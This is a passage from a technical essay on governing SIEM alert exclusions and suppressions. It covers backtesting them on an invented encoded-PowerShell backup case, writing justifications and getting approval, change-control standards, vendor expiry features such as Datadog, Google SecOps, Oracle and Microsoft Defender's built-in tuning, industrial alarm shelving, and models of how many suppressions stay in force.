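A backtest runs a proposed change over past logs to see which events and alerts the change would have hidden. In an example with invented numbers, the company's rule on encoded PowerShell raised 1,640 alerts in the past four weeks, 1,600 from scheduled backups and 40 from other activity. The team backtests three possible exclusions for PowerShell commands that the launcher starts.

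| What the exclusion tests | Backup alerts removed (of 1,600) | Other alerts hidden (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the launcher | 1,600 | 20 |
| Full path and signer of the launcher | 1,600 | 16 |
| Path, signer, account, launcher's parent process and server group | 1,590 | 0 |

The three exclusions remove nearly the same number of backup alerts, so a team that counted only those alerts would probably exclude by the launcher's name, which is the easiest to write. But that exclusion also hides 20 other alerts. Four of them came from files called `bkrun.exe` outside the vendor's folder. Three of the four came from an unpacked installer, and the other came from a file that ran from a user's Downloads folder, which nobody can explain. The exclusion for `gc_worker.exe` in frack113's PowerShell rule has the same flaw, since it applies to any program of that name in any folder.

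A suppression that tests the full path and the vendor's signature no longer hides those four alerts, but it still hides 16 that involve the genuine launcher. Nine came from administrators running it by hand under their own accounts, and seven came from laptops where another team had installed the same product. All 16 may be harmless, but the team did not investigate this activity when it decided that the nightly backups were safe.

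The narrowest version, given in full earlier, hides none of the 40. It still lets through alerts for ten backups that ran on a standby server while one of the usual 12 was under repair. At three minutes each, handling those ten alerts takes half an hour over four weeks, compared with 80 hours for all 1,600.

Even this version covers any script that the backup service runs, so an attacker who controls the service can run scripts without triggering the detection. The team could narrow the exclusion again by also matching the encoded command, which would work if the script is identical every night. If the script contains the date, the encoded text changes daily and the exclusion never matches.

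Songer favours the narrow approach in *Volume Shadow Copy Deletion via PowerShell*, Elastic's guidance for a related rule, and tells analysts to build an exception from the program, its parent, a stable part of the command line, the account and the machine together. Songer warns against exceptions that test only `powershell.exe` or the process name, and advises creating an exception only if the same combination recurs consistently in earlier alerts. In the example, that check would separate the scheduled backups from the administrators' occasional manual runs.

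Not every product can express all these conditions. Google's exclusion queries reject field names with more than six parts. The documentation's example is the field that holds the name of a program's signer, so an analyst could test the program's path but not that field.

Google provides a backtest for exclusions. In September 2025, its guide described a "Run Test" button that evaluated an exclusion against two weeks of recorded detections. According to its newer documentation, the console uses the last 30 days, and a test run through the API can cover a chosen interval. Both the exclusions and the test apply only to rules that Google supplies, so customers who write their own rules must put exclusions in the rule text. The test reports how many detections the exclusion would have removed, so someone still has to read them and separate the intended ones from the rest. In the example, that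 means reading at most 20 unexpected alerts, which takes about an hour.

### What a backtest cannot show

A backtest covers only what happened in the period it tests. The narrowest exclusion hid none of the 40 other alerts, but it would hide an intruder who took over the backup service next month. The backtest doesn't measure that risk because the four weeks of logs contain no such intruder. Testing a full year would include quarterly and annual jobs and better show which harmless activity the exclusion affects, but it would still cover only past attacks.

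The logs can also contain past attacks that no one noticed. If the team identified the 1,600 backup alerts by account and server without decoding the scripts, an intruder's command could be among them, and the backtest would count it as noise successfully removed.

A team can fill part of the gap by writing a made-up log record for each attack it worries about, such as the stolen service account running a command from an ordinary shell on SRV-03, and checking whether the rule still raises an alert. In this example, the rule would still alert with the narrow exclusion, because neither the launcher nor the backup service started the command, but not with an exclusion on the service account alone. Such tests cover only attacks that someone thought of, but unlike past logs they can include attacks that have never happened to the company.

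### Exclusions that break and multiply

The usual objection to narrow exclusions is that they are hard to maintain. An exclusion that specifies every detail stops working when the software is next updated, and the alerts return. The team then has a long list of exclusions to keep fixing.

Thijs Lecomte, a consultant who leads a SOC team, describes in Practical 365 a customer whose ServiceNow system triggered an incident every night during its backup. An exclusion for these incidents could test the command line, the server, the software's name and its version. Lecomte advised leaving out the version, because the next upgrade would have broken the exclusion. He acknowledges that a new version might run its backup differently and no longer cause the false positive, in which case the exclusion should end, but he leaves that to periodic reviews.

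This seems the right compromise, and it suggests choosing conditions in general that stay the same when the legitimate software is updated but are hard for an attacker to match. A signature usually meets both requirements. A version number fails the first, and so does a hash (a fingerprint of a file's exact contents). A path usually works, although some products put the version number in a folder name. A wildcard for that one folder, as in `C:\Program Files\Bkup\*\bkrun.exe`, would still work after updates, and only someone who could write to Program Files could match it.

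Some narrow exclusions will break anyway. The false positives then return, so the team knows at once that something has changed, whereas it may never find out that a broad exclusion has hidden an attack. Still, a broken exclusion for the backup tool would bring back 20 hours of work a week until someone fixed it, and a team that goes through this every month will be tempted to exclude the whole directory.

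The number of exclusions alone does not determine how much they hide. Twelve exclusions that each cover one server hide the same events as one exclusion that lists all 12. However, more exclusions require more upkeep, and their combined effect grows even when each is reasonable on its own. If an exclusion refers to a server group that the company maintains elsewhere, nobody has to edit the exclusion when a server joins the group, but anyone who can edit the group can widen the exclusion. Google's exclusion queries cannot refer to outside lists, so each server has to appear in the query itself.

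### Scope controls in Exabeam and Datadog

Default settings affect scope too, because people in a hurry tend to leave them alone. Exabeam's *Manage Analytics Rule Exclusions* describes a SIEM in which an analyst sets a condition for an exclusion and applies it to particular rules, families of related rules or all rules. The default is all rules. If the backup company's analyst entered the service account as the condition and left the default in place, no analytics rule would raise an alert on that account's activity, not even the rules meant to detect that the account had been stolen.

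The condition contains the machines, accounts and field values, and can also refer to context tables, which are lists of reference data similar to Sentinel's watchlists.

Exabeam allows up to 1,000 exclusions. An analyst can save one in a disabled state, which leaves time to backtest it or get a second opinion. Enabling an exclusion restarts the analytics engine and can take up to ten minutes, so Exabeam recommends enabling several at once. If an expected alert then fails to appear, the team has several new exclusions to check. Exabeam's *Tune Analytics Rules* describes a list that shows how many rules each exclusion covers, which makes it easy to find those left at the default scope.

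Datadog, a cloud monitoring company that also sells a SIEM, lets analysts write a suppression condition inside one detection rule or create a separate suppression that covers several rules, according to its *Suppressions*. A separate suppression can have an expiration date.

A separate suppression can also cover rules written after it. Datadog's *Get suppressions affecting future rule* shows that the system stores the choice of rules as a search query. The example query selects every log rule for CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in a cloud account, so the suppression would apply from the start to any CloudTrail log rule added later. The page also describes how a program can submit a draft rule and get back the suppressions that would affect it. A team could make this check routine whenever it adds a rule.

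Datadog's suppressions can test either an alert, which Datadog calls a signal, or the log events behind it. A suppression that tests the signal applies only when Datadog creates the signal, but the signal can take in more events afterward. For example, if a suppression is meant to exclude a backup account, that account's events can still join a signal that another user's activity has already created. A suppression that tests log events keeps matching events out of both new and existing signals, and Datadog recommends it as the more reliable way to exclude a specific activity.

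However, the recommended kind of suppression can hide more than the activity it names. Suppose a rule raises an alert after ten failed logins from one address, and an intruder at that address fails to log in to the backup account four times and to other accounts six times. If a suppression removes the backup account's events before the rule counts them, the rule counts only six failures and raises no alert, so the attempts on the other accounts go unreported too.

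## Justification and approval before a suppression takes effect

Even the narrowest exclusion for the backup tool hides some activity, so somebody has to decide whether the time it saves analysts is worth that loss. Exclusions in public Sigma rules usually stay in force for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore advise organisations that use those rules to treat the merge, the step that makes an edit part of the ruleset, as the last review an exclusion will receive. The approver needs a written justification to judge the exclusion by.

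### What a justification contains

A useful justification lets a reviewer who never saw the alerts judge the suppression, and lets someone who finds it years later work out whether anyone still needs it. The table shows a complete request for the narrowest exclusion in the earlier backtest. Its details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Part | Request for the backup tool |
|---|---|
| Activity | Every night, `bkagent.exe` starts `bkrun.exe`, which runs encoded PowerShell commands as `CORP\svc-backup` on 12 named servers. The rule raises about 400 alerts a week. |
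| Evidence that it is harmless | An analyst decoded all 1,590 commands that the exclusion would have hidden in the past four weeks. Apart from the date, each contains the same script, which matches the vendor's published copy. |
| Owner who confirmed it | The head of the storage team, who runs the backup service, confirmed the account, servers and schedule by phone on 3 March. |
| Alternatives rejected | Excluding the launcher by name would have hidden 20 other alerts, and excluding it by path and signer would have hidden 16. An exact match on the command would fail each time the date changed. The vendor offers no way to turn off the encoding. |
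| Coverage lost | The rule will miss any encoded command that the backup service runs through its launcher on these servers, including an intruder's. It will still catch the account running one from an ordinary shell. |
| Condition that would end the need | The company replaces the tool, or the vendor stops encoding the commands. |

The head of the storage team can confirm that the company runs this tool on these servers, but not that every command came from it, so the analyst also had to decode the commands. Decoding alone wouldn't be enough, because a script can look like routine administration no matter who runs it. An owner can also explain what the logs don't show, such as who runs an undocumented scanner like the one at the Illinois centre.

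Elastic similarly advises analysts to confirm a false positive with the responsible team before excluding it, in its notes to a rule that passes on alerts from Microsoft Defender. In the same notes, which appear in detection.fyi's *Microsoft Defender XDR Alert External Alerts*, Elastic also suggests filtering out activity that Defender has already marked as a false positive. A team that does this accepts Defender's future verdicts too, so its justification should explain why it trusts them.

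The lost coverage is probably the hardest part to write, because the author has to think about what an attacker could do rather than about the software causing the noise. The condition that would end the need for the suppression is easier, but even a good explanation can omit it. For example, Florian Roth's comment about Defender upgrades gives a sound reason for the filter in the scheduled-task rule, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that neither the rule nor the repository records when to reconsider the filter.

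An analyst in a hurry might give only "noisy, known good" as the justification. "Noisy" describes the number of alerts, which is not evidence that the activity is harmless. "Known good" leaves out which activity is meant, who knows it is good and how they found out. The same words would fit all three exclusions in the backtest, including the one that hides an unexplained `bkrun.exe` in a user's Downloads folder. A reviewer would have to repeat the investigation or take the analyst's word.

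Decoding the commands and reaching the owner for a full justification might take half a day. That is little compared with 20 hours a week spent on alerts, but a lot for an exclusion that would remove two alerts a month. If every request requires the same effort, people will probably start filling in the form with stock phrases.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest focusing the effort by requiring an argument for any exclusion that is both broad and easy for an attacker to match. Few path values in their grid met both conditions. A short justification might be enough for a value that names a specific file in a protected folder.

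### How often maintainers record a reason

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also checked whether Sigma's maintainers had given false alarms as the reason for their changes. They searched the subject lines of commits (saved edits with a message) for terms such as "false positive", "noisy", "benign" and "legitimate". They matched 1,203 of the 1,642 added exclusions to a single commit. The other 439 were added on days with several commits, so they reported those separately.

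| Type of revision | Matched revisions | Share with false-positive language |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion added | 1,203 | 30.9% |
| Exclusion withdrawn | 186 | 15.6% |
| All others | 4,528 | 3.0% |

The researchers describe 30.9 per cent as a minimum for how often a false alarm prompted an exclusion, because most Sigma subject lines are terse. They rely instead on the ratio between the first and last rows, which is 10.3 to 1. This ratio is good evidence that their test detects added exclusions, since the test never used the messages. Maintainers were also more likely to mention a false alarm than to use words such as "filter" or "exclude", which only describe the edit and appeared for 10.8 per cent of the added exclusions.

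The 30.9 per cent figure is a poor measure of how many exclusions have a proper justification. Roth's message for the `taskhostw.exe` change was "fix: FPs noticed with Aurora", a reference to a monitoring tool that runs Sigma rules. That is a reason for the edit, but not evidence that the activity was harmless. A search of subject lines also misses reasons recorded elsewhere, such as Roth's comment about Defender upgrades. The share of exclusions with enough evidence for a reviewer could therefore be higher or lower. Maintainers of public rules also cannot check with the owner of every backup server their rules cover, whereas a SOC usually can.

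### From request to deployment

Under detection-as-code, a team keeps its rules and exclusions in version-controlled files and changes them only through edits that colleagues have reviewed and software has tested. For the backup tool, the analyst first adds the exclusion to a copy of the rule file and opens a pull request, a proposed edit that others can discuss before anyone merges it. The pull request includes the justification and the backtest results.

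Automated checks then run and can confirm that the edited rule still translates into a query the SIEM accepts, that the author has completed every part of the justification, and that made-up attack records still raise an alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose checking how broad the exclusion is and how easily an attacker could match it. An exclusion that tests only the name `bkrun.exe` should fail that check, so the author would have to justify or narrow it.

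They also propose a warning in the pull request if the exclusion narrows the only rule for an attack technique. In the Sigma collection, 84 of the 329 techniques covered have just one rule. This check relies on the technique labels that rule authors assign, which are sometimes wrong or missing. One Sigma rule detects failed attempts to open the database of Windows services but is labeled with a technique in which attackers list open windows. In the main collection, 348 of the 3,110 rules are labeled only with an attacker's general aim. A warning is therefore a good reason to look closer, but another rule doesn't necessarily cover the gap when no warning appears.

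Someone other than the author then reviews the exclusion, because software can check that the owner's name is present but not that the owner agreed. The reviewer reads the evidence, looks at any unexpected alerts in the backtest, calls the owner if something is unclear, and considers how an intruder might use the exclusion. The reviewer needs more than the edit itself. In the hand check of Sigma revisions, it was often unclear from the edit even whether a change had narrowed the rule. The reviewer must also decide whether the hidden activity is harmless, which depends on the company's network.

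A reviewer from the same shift knows the alerts well but also wants them to stop. For a broad exclusion, someone who investigates intrusions or tests the company's defences might be more sceptical. A small SOC may not be able to spare such a person for every review, so it could involve them only when an exclusion fails an automated check.

Elastic's maturity model for teams that manage detection rules recommends peer review for 50 per cent of rules at the third of five levels and at least 90 per cent at the fifth. Because these targets are percentages of rules, a rule that a colleague reviewed when it was new could count towards them even if nobody reviewed the exclusions added later.

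The repository should block the edit from being merged until the checks have passed and the reviewer has approved it. It should also cancel the approval if the author changes the request afterwards. Otherwise, an author could get approval for 12 servers and then add 50 more.

Finally, a deployment program translates the merged rule and installs it in the SIEM. The team can then run a harmless encoded command from an ordinary shell on one of the 12 servers to confirm that the rule still raises an alert. After the next nightly backup, the team can confirm that the expected alerts have stopped.

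This process covers only what is in the repository. If an exclusion refers to a server group or watchlist stored elsewhere, the team can bring that list into the repository or require the same approval for changes to it.

### Urgent changes and changes made in the console

Suppose a faulty update at two in the morning makes the backup tool restart its script every few seconds on all 12 servers. The update also moves the launcher to another folder, so the exclusion no longer matches. Thousands of alerts reach the one analyst on duty, who has no colleague awake to review a pull request. Waiting until morning would leave every other alert hard to find in the queue.

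The analyst should be able to suppress the alerts at once and get approval afterwards, but with tighter limits than usual. The urgent suppression should cover only these servers and this program, and should end within a day or so unless someone approves it. Where the product allows, the suppression should hide alerts after the system creates them, as Splunk's suppressions do, so the reviewer can read what was hidden overnight.

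A reviewer who is asked to approve a suppression after it has taken effect must still be able to reject it. If they do, removing the suppression only restores future alerts, so someone must also review the ones it has already hidden. An intruder who knew about the procedure could trigger a flood of false alarms to get a suppression put in place, which is another reason to investigate the cause of a flood as well as the alarms themselves.

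The analyst may also apply an urgent suppression directly in the SIEM's console, bypassing the repository. The result depends on the product. The next deployment may overwrite an edit to the rule, and the alerts will return without anyone knowing why. A separate suppression that the deployment program doesn't manage may stay in force indefinitely, and a colleague who reads the repository will believe the rule still covers the activity.

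A team can prevent most changes that bypass approval by giving only the deployment program permission to change rules and suppressions, with a separate account for emergencies. It can also compare the live settings with the repository every day and ask about each difference. The comparison has to include the values in lists.

### What change-control standards require

Organisations already have rules for approving changes to their computer systems. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a family of controls for this. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces that family from version 5.2.0 of the catalogue and marks which controls the US government requires of cloud services in classes B, C and D, where D has the most requirements.

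| Control | What it requires | FedRAMP classes | Equivalent for a suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | Review each controlled change, approve or reject it, and keep records | C, D | A decision on each pull request |
| CM-3(1) | Use automation to block changes until the approvals arrive | D | A repository that refuses unapproved merges |
| CM-3(2) | Test changes before completing them | C, D | A backtest and made-up attack records |
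| CM-4 | Analyse the security impact beforehand | B, C, D | A statement of the coverage lost |
| CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | B, C, D | Limited permissions in the console |
| CM-5(4) | Require two people to authorise chosen changes | None | A second approver for broad exclusions |

None of these controls mentions detection rules or suppressions. CM-3 requires the organisation to determine which types of change it will control, so a company could comply and still leave suppressions out. This could easily happen by accident, because people usually associate change control with servers and software, and an analyst who suppresses a noisy alert may not think of it as changing a system. A SOC that wants its suppressions covered should add them to the company's list of controlled changes.

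NIST's discussion of CM-3, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, lists justification among the elements of change control and includes unscheduled and unauthorised changes. Local versions can be more specific, such as Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, which says the process should address how staff identify and deploy emergency changes. Together, these provisions would cover a suppression added overnight or an edit made in the console.

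European financial firms have separate rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). According to its introductory text, changes of any scale carry risks, and one function should approve changes while others request and implement them. The binding provision, *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), requires firms to have mechanisms that ensure the approving function is independent of the others. It applies to all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems or "security parameters".

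Suppressions aren't on that list either, but a setting that determines which attacks raise an alert is arguably a security parameter. If so, a bank has less freedom to leave suppressions out than it would under CM-3. The EU rule may also require more than a reviewer who isn't the author. If two analysts approve each other's exclusions, every change has a second reader, but both belong to the function that requests the changes. According to the regulation's introduction, requirements should be proportionate to a firm's size and risks, so it's unclear how much separation a regulator would expect from a small SOC.

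### Approval by default in Microsoft Defender

In 2026 Microsoft began adding suppressions to its customers' systems that took effect unless the customer objected. They are built-in tuning rules for Defender XDR, which brings together alerts from Microsoft's security tools. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026) describes the first 12, which apply to informational and low-severity alerts about email.

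| Built-in rules | Review period began | Active by default |
|---|---|---|
| 12 for Office 365, first notice | 25 January | 5 February |
| Six for Defender for Endpoint | 8 February | 18 February |
| The same 12 for Office 365, second notice | 22 February | 3 March |
| One for data loss prevention | By 1 September | 12 October |

Customers had between nine and 11 days to review the first three sets of rules. They had less time for the first set because Microsoft published the notice on 28 January, three days after the review period began. Neowin's *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts* (2026) reported that the rules took effect after the review period ended. On 20 February Microsoft announced the same 12 rules again with later dates, but did not explain why or say which customers the new dates applied to. By April, according to Microsoft's *What's new*, the built-in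 rules had moved from preview to general availability.

The 12 email rules cover user reports of suspected malware or phishing, notices that Defender has removed malicious messages after delivery, and warnings that an entry in the customer's allow and block list is about to expire. For some of these alerts, Defender starts an automated investigation and returns the alert to the queue as new if the result needs a person's attention. Microsoft limited this to "selected alerts" and did not specify which of the 12 types qualify.

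According to itelio's *New built in alert tuning rules for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a copy of Microsoft's notice, some of the six rules for individual machines resolve the alert automatically, and the others turn it into one of the "behavior" records described earlier. The rule due on 12 October will do the latter to every alert from Microsoft's data loss prevention tool, which detects sensitive information leaving an organisation.

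Microsoft argues that with the defaults, analysts will see fewer unimportant alerts and lose no evidence. When Microsoft (2026) announced the data loss prevention rule, it pointed out that the records would remain in two searchable tables and the alerts would still appear in a separate portal. Customers can disable any built-in rule at any time. Microsoft also says that the rules for email and individual machines do not affect automated investigations or email notifications. These are advantages over an exclusion. Microsoft presumably knows better than any single customer how often such alerts lead to anything.

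Still, an analyst has to think of searching those tables, whereas analysts can notice an alert in the queue without already suspecting a problem. Software can miss the alerts too. Microsoft warned that programs that collect data loss prevention alerts through its usual interface would have to run searches through a different one. If a company overlooked this, its own automated responses could stop.

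Adversary Lab's newsletter on Microsoft cloud security (*Microsoft is auto-closing your alerts*, 2026) welcomed the reduction in noise but objected that Microsoft had chosen which alerts to close. It singled out alerts about messages removed after delivery and about investigations started by an administrator, which some SOCs use in their daily work. It also described the automated investigations as a safety net that runs on Microsoft's logic.

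This criticism seems right. In its notices, Microsoft gives the general reason that the alerts are mostly informational or low in severity, but nobody has confirmed that the activity is harmless on a particular customer's network. If a customer does nothing, the outcome is the same whether its SOC studied and agreed with the rules or never saw the notice. Companies that manage several Microsoft environments can also copy their choice of built-in rules from one to all the others, so one missed notice could affect many networks.

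A SOC can treat each notice like a request from a colleague. Someone counts the past month's alerts of each type, checks how many led to action, and finds out whether other software depends on them. A second person then decides which rules to keep, and the team records the decision and the reasons for it. Customers had six weeks to do this for the data loss prevention rule. The earlier periods of nine to 11 days would have been enough only if someone was already watching for Microsoft's notices.

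## Expiry: suppressions that end on a set date

An approval reflects what the reviewer knew on one day. The head of the storage team confirmed the backup tool's servers and schedule on 3 March, but the company might replace the tool in July and forget to remove the exclusion. If the exclusion has an expiry date, the alerts will resume after that date even if everyone has forgotten about it.

### From start date to lapse

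Suppose the team merges the backup exclusion on 9 March with a six-month term. Two weeks before 9 September, a program sends a warning with the justification, scope and end date to the analyst who wrote the exclusion, and to the SOC's shared address in case that analyst has left. The team can renew the exclusion, narrow it or let it end. If nobody acts, it lapses on 9 September and that night's backups raise alerts again.

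A renewal should need the same approval as a new suppression, and fresh evidence that the activity is still harmless. Otherwise an analyst could get approval for six months and then keep moving the expiry date.

The most important choice is what happens when nobody answers the warning. If the system only sends a reminder and nobody reads it, the suppression stays in force. Letting the suppression lapse by default creates some noise for analysts, but nobody has to remember to remove it.

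A Sigma rule can't switch off one of its filters on a set date. The team can record the end date next to the filter and have the deployment program leave out expired filters every night. If that program stops running, expired filters will stay in the SIEM, so the daily comparison between the repository and the live settings should also check for them.

Like any other removal, a lapse restores only future alerts. An intrusion that the exclusion hid in June won't raise an alert in September.

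### Expiry in Datadog, Google SecOps and Oracle

Datadog's separate suppressions can have a start date and an end date, both optional. According to Datadog's *Create a suppression rule*, a suppression stops hiding signals once its expiration date has passed, and the documentation mentions no further step. Its example, for low-severity signals in a test environment, lasts 11 days. If an analyst leaves the end date blank, the suppression never expires. A team that wants every suppression to expire has to check for blank end dates itself, perhaps with a short daily script. It should also restrict who can edit suppressions, because Datadog lets every user do so by default, and any of them could postpone an expiry.

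Google SecOps customers can build expiring suppressions from general-purpose parts. *Adoption Guide* (Muhammad and Martinez, 2025) describes a design that closes alerts after the system creates them. After investigating a false positive, an analyst enters the machine, address or account to suppress and a number of days. A playbook then adds a row to a table of active suppressions, with the detection rule, the expiry time and the original case. When a new alert arrives, another playbook step looks for a row with the same rule and any machine, address or account in the alert. If it finds one, it tags and closes the case.

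A scheduled job, perhaps daily, deletes expired rows from the active table and can email a summary of the deletions. Because the active table keeps changing, the design includes a second table that preserves the history of each suppression.

Muhammad and Martinez's published matching condition checks the rule and the entity but not the expiry time, so an expired row continues to close alerts until the job deletes it. If the job runs daily, this lasts at most a day, but if the job fails, the suppression could continue indefinitely. Comparing the expiry time with the current time in the matching step would fix this. The emailed summary arrives after the deletion, so it can't serve as a warning.

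The design's scope is also fairly broad. An entry for the backup tool's service account would close all alerts the encoded-PowerShell rule raises about that account, on every machine. A short expiry period limits how long this lasts, but the entry would still be a poor substitute for the narrow exclusion.

Oracle sells software that banks use to detect financial crime. A customer's ordinary business can repeatedly trigger the same detection scenario, producing false positives. Oracle's *Event Suppression* describes how bank staff can suppress new alerts from a particular scenario about one customer or account. Staff choose how long the suppression lasts from a list, which offers three, six, nine or 12 months unless an administrator has changed it. The detection engine applies the suppression only after someone approves it. Staff can then change it or end it early.

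Once the end date arrives, the bank has to run a batch job to mark the suppression as expired. It's unclear from Oracle's guide whether an overdue suppression keeps closing alerts until the job runs, so a bank should test this. The fixed list of terms is useful because a person can't enter 3,650 days by mistake or to avoid a review. Muhammad and Martinez give no maximum number of days in their design.

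### Alarm shelving in industrial plants

People who run refineries, pipelines and power stations also silence alarms and forget about them. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) describes the control room of a particle accelerator, where operators bypass alarms to suit each experiment and have to remember which ones. Some keep personal lists. One operator bypassed an alarm and forgot about it until they noticed a problem with the system. Such mistakes usually cause minor delays but can make the beam fail.

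In the process industries, operators can shelve a nuisance alarm, which removes it from the main display for a limited time before the control system brings it back. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) suggested time limits so that operators would not shelve an important alarm and forget it. It also recommended recording a reason, a responsible person and an expected duration for any temporary change to an alarm, possibly with an automatic notice when that time was up.

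According to the consultancy exida's *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*, both IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (current edition 2022), and its American counterpart, ISA-18.2, now require control systems to provide shelving. It adds that many plants hesitate to let operators use shelving.

SA Instrumentation & Control's *Yokogawa’s alarm shelving capability* (2018), a trade article promoting one vendor's product, summarises the standards' definition of shelving as a temporary measure that the operator starts, with engineering controls to ensure that the alarm returns. The standards treat it separately from suppression that depends on the plant's state and from taking an alarm out of service, for example during maintenance. The article also warns that if an operator disables an alarm outright, someone has to track it outside the control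 system, and a forgotten alarm may stay off for good.

Commercial plant control systems work this way. In Rockwell Automation's *Shelve alarms*, the operator enters a duration, and the shelved alarm disappears from the banner but stays in the alarm summary. WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression* describes a similar timer, a list of currently shelved alarms and a dashboard that updates the count every 30 seconds. A SOC could easily copy this display.

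Plants also check silenced alarms while the timers run. EEMUA 191, an industry guideline, recommends fewer than 30 shelved alarms at a time, and SA Instrumentation & Control advises reviewing them daily. US pipeline regulations in the eCFR require operators to identify, at least once a calendar month, safety-related points whose alarms have been inhibited for longer than the associated work requires.

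Shelving is only a partial model for a SOC. If a tank's level is still too low when the shelving ends, the alarm returns and the operator can act, but an intrusion hidden by a suppression may be over by the time the suppression expires. Shelving also covers one known alarm, whereas a suppression covers any event that meets its conditions, including events nobody anticipated.

There appears to be no published trial of expiry in a SOC. Muhammad and Martinez explain how to build their system but report no results from using it. Time-limited shelving also seems to lack measured results, since the nearest experiments tested other ways of reducing alarms.

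- In an experiment that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reported, six two-person crews of nuclear plant operators worked with eight different alarm designs. Every crew detected and handled the disturbances, and the designs had few significant effects. With six crews, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.
- Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, reviewed earlier evidence and concluded that reducing alarms had helped less than people expected, apparently because it took information away from operators.
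- Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes an experiment in which better-chosen alarms and automation did improve performance.

The case for expiry dates is that they prevent a forgotten suppression from lasting for years, and a team can estimate the burden they add. Nothing above establishes that they lead to fewer missed attacks.

### Ending on an event instead of a date

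A suppression can also end when a particular event occurs. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging data between industrial systems, defines both options for shelving. Timed shelving lasts for a fixed period, however often the alarm starts and stops. One-shot shelving ends when the alarm next clears. For example, an operator can shelve the low-level alarm on a tank that is out of use, and the shelving ends once the tank is back in operation. The standard also allows a maximum time for one-shot shelving, in case the alarm never clears.

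For the backup exclusion, the obvious event is the removal of the tool. If the company uninstalls it in July, the exclusion ends in July, whereas a six-month term would leave it in force until September. A program could check the software inventory each day and end the exclusion when the tool is gone from all 12 servers. It could also drop each server from the exclusion once the tool is uninstalled there.

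An event-based ending works only if something reliably detects the event. An uninstaller may leave files behind, so the inventory still lists the tool. A retired server may stay in the inventory for years. Other events, such as the vendor's decision to stop encoding its commands, are hard to detect automatically.

A new version of the detection rule is easier to notice and could matter just as much, because the reviewer approved the exclusion for the old version. If a maintainer extends the rule to catch another way of hiding commands, the exclusion will hide those matches too. If the maintainer instead corrects an imprecise pattern, the team may no longer need the exclusion. Ending exclusions with every new version would be excessive, since correcting a typo in the description would bring back 400 backup alerts a week. It makes more sense to ask for a new decision when the detection logic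 changes, and to let the exclusion lapse if no one decides by a set deadline.

It is safest to set both an event and a date, and end the suppression at whichever comes first. The team also has to decide what happens when it can't tell whether the event has occurred. After a restart, a control system that follows the OPC Foundation's standard returns an alarm to normal if it can't determine whether the alarm was shelved. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate similarly advises against suppressing an alarm based on an untrustworthy signal. By the same reasoning, if the software inventory stops updating, the backup exclusion should end after a short warning.

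### How many suppressions remain in force

Expiry dates reduce the number of suppressions in force only if people let some suppressions lapse. When suppressions end as fast as they are added, the number in force equals the number added per month times their average lifetime in months, by Little's law from queueing theory. If a SOC adds 60 suppressions a month, each lasts three months and nobody renews any, 60 × 3 = 180 are in force.

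Now suppose that the SOC renews a share *r* of them each time they come due. Every suppression serves a first term, a share *r* serves a second, *r*² a third, and so on. The average number of terms is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*). For *A* additions a month and a term of *T* months:

- standing suppressions = *A* × *T* / (1 − *r*)
- decisions due each month = *A* / (1 − *r*)

The second formula follows from the first because each suppression comes due once every *T* months.

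| Share renewed each time | Average lifetime | Standing suppressions | Decisions due each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 180 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 360 | 120 |
| 0.87 | About 23 months | About 1,385 | About 462 |

Routine renewal therefore recreates the buildup of suppressions that expiry was meant to prevent, and adds work. At ten minutes each, 462 decisions a month take 77 hours. Under that pressure, people are likely to renew suppressions without reviewing them, which raises *r* and produces more decisions.

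The number of active suppressions takes years to level off. A SOC that starts with none and renews 87 per cent at each expiry has about 590 after one year and 930 after two. If none ever ended, it would have 720 and 1,440. Because the difference is small at first, a team should track the share it renews as well as the total.

The 0.87 here is an invented quarterly renewal rate. It is separate from Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's estimate that 86.7 per cent of Sigma exclusions were in force after three years, which would correspond to renewing about 98.8 per cent each quarter.

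The formula also assumes that every suppression has the same chance of renewal. Suppose half of the 60 monthly additions are for one-off events and half are for software the company will keep permanently. The SOC renews half at the first expiry, so *r* looks healthy at 0.5, but it will renew that same half every time, and the total will grow by 30 a month without levelling off. For permanent activity, the team must either find a lasting fix, such as a vendor setting that stops the noise, or accept that some suppressions will stay.

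A low renewal rate can also be misleading because a suppression may lapse and an analyst may write the same suppression again when the noise returns. The SOC then records a lapse and a new addition, not a renewal. Linking each new suppression to any earlier one with the same conditions would reveal these cases.

### Choosing a term

Shorter terms create more work. The length of the term does not appear in the formula for monthly decisions, but *r* depends on it. Nearly every suppression is still needed after one month, while many are no longer needed after a year.

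Suppose the need for a suppression lasts 12 months on average and is equally likely to end in any month. Suppose also that reviewers renew exactly the suppressions the SOC still needs. The share they renew is *e*^(−*T*/12). With 60 additions a month, the SOC always needs 720 suppressions, and any others are left over from activity that has stopped.

| Term | Share renewed | Standing | No longer needed | Decisions due each month |
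|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 750 | 30 | 750 |
| 3 months | 78% | 814 | 94 | 271 |
| 6 months | 61% | 915 | 195 | 152 |
| 12 months | 37% | 1,139 | 419 | 95 |

Lengthening the term from one month to three cuts 479 decisions a month but leaves 64 more unneeded suppressions in force. Lengthening it from six months to 12 cuts only 57 decisions a month and leaves 224 more. On these assumptions, a default of three to six months seems reasonable. A shorter default would suit a SOC whose software changes more often.

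Suppressions need different terms, partly because some activities recur more often than others. For example, a finance server might run encoded PowerShell to archive its records on the last day of each quarter. An analyst sees the alerts on 31 March and suppresses them for 90 days. The suppression ends on 29 June, the day before the next run, so it never hides an archive alert, but for 90 days it hides any other alert that meets its conditions.

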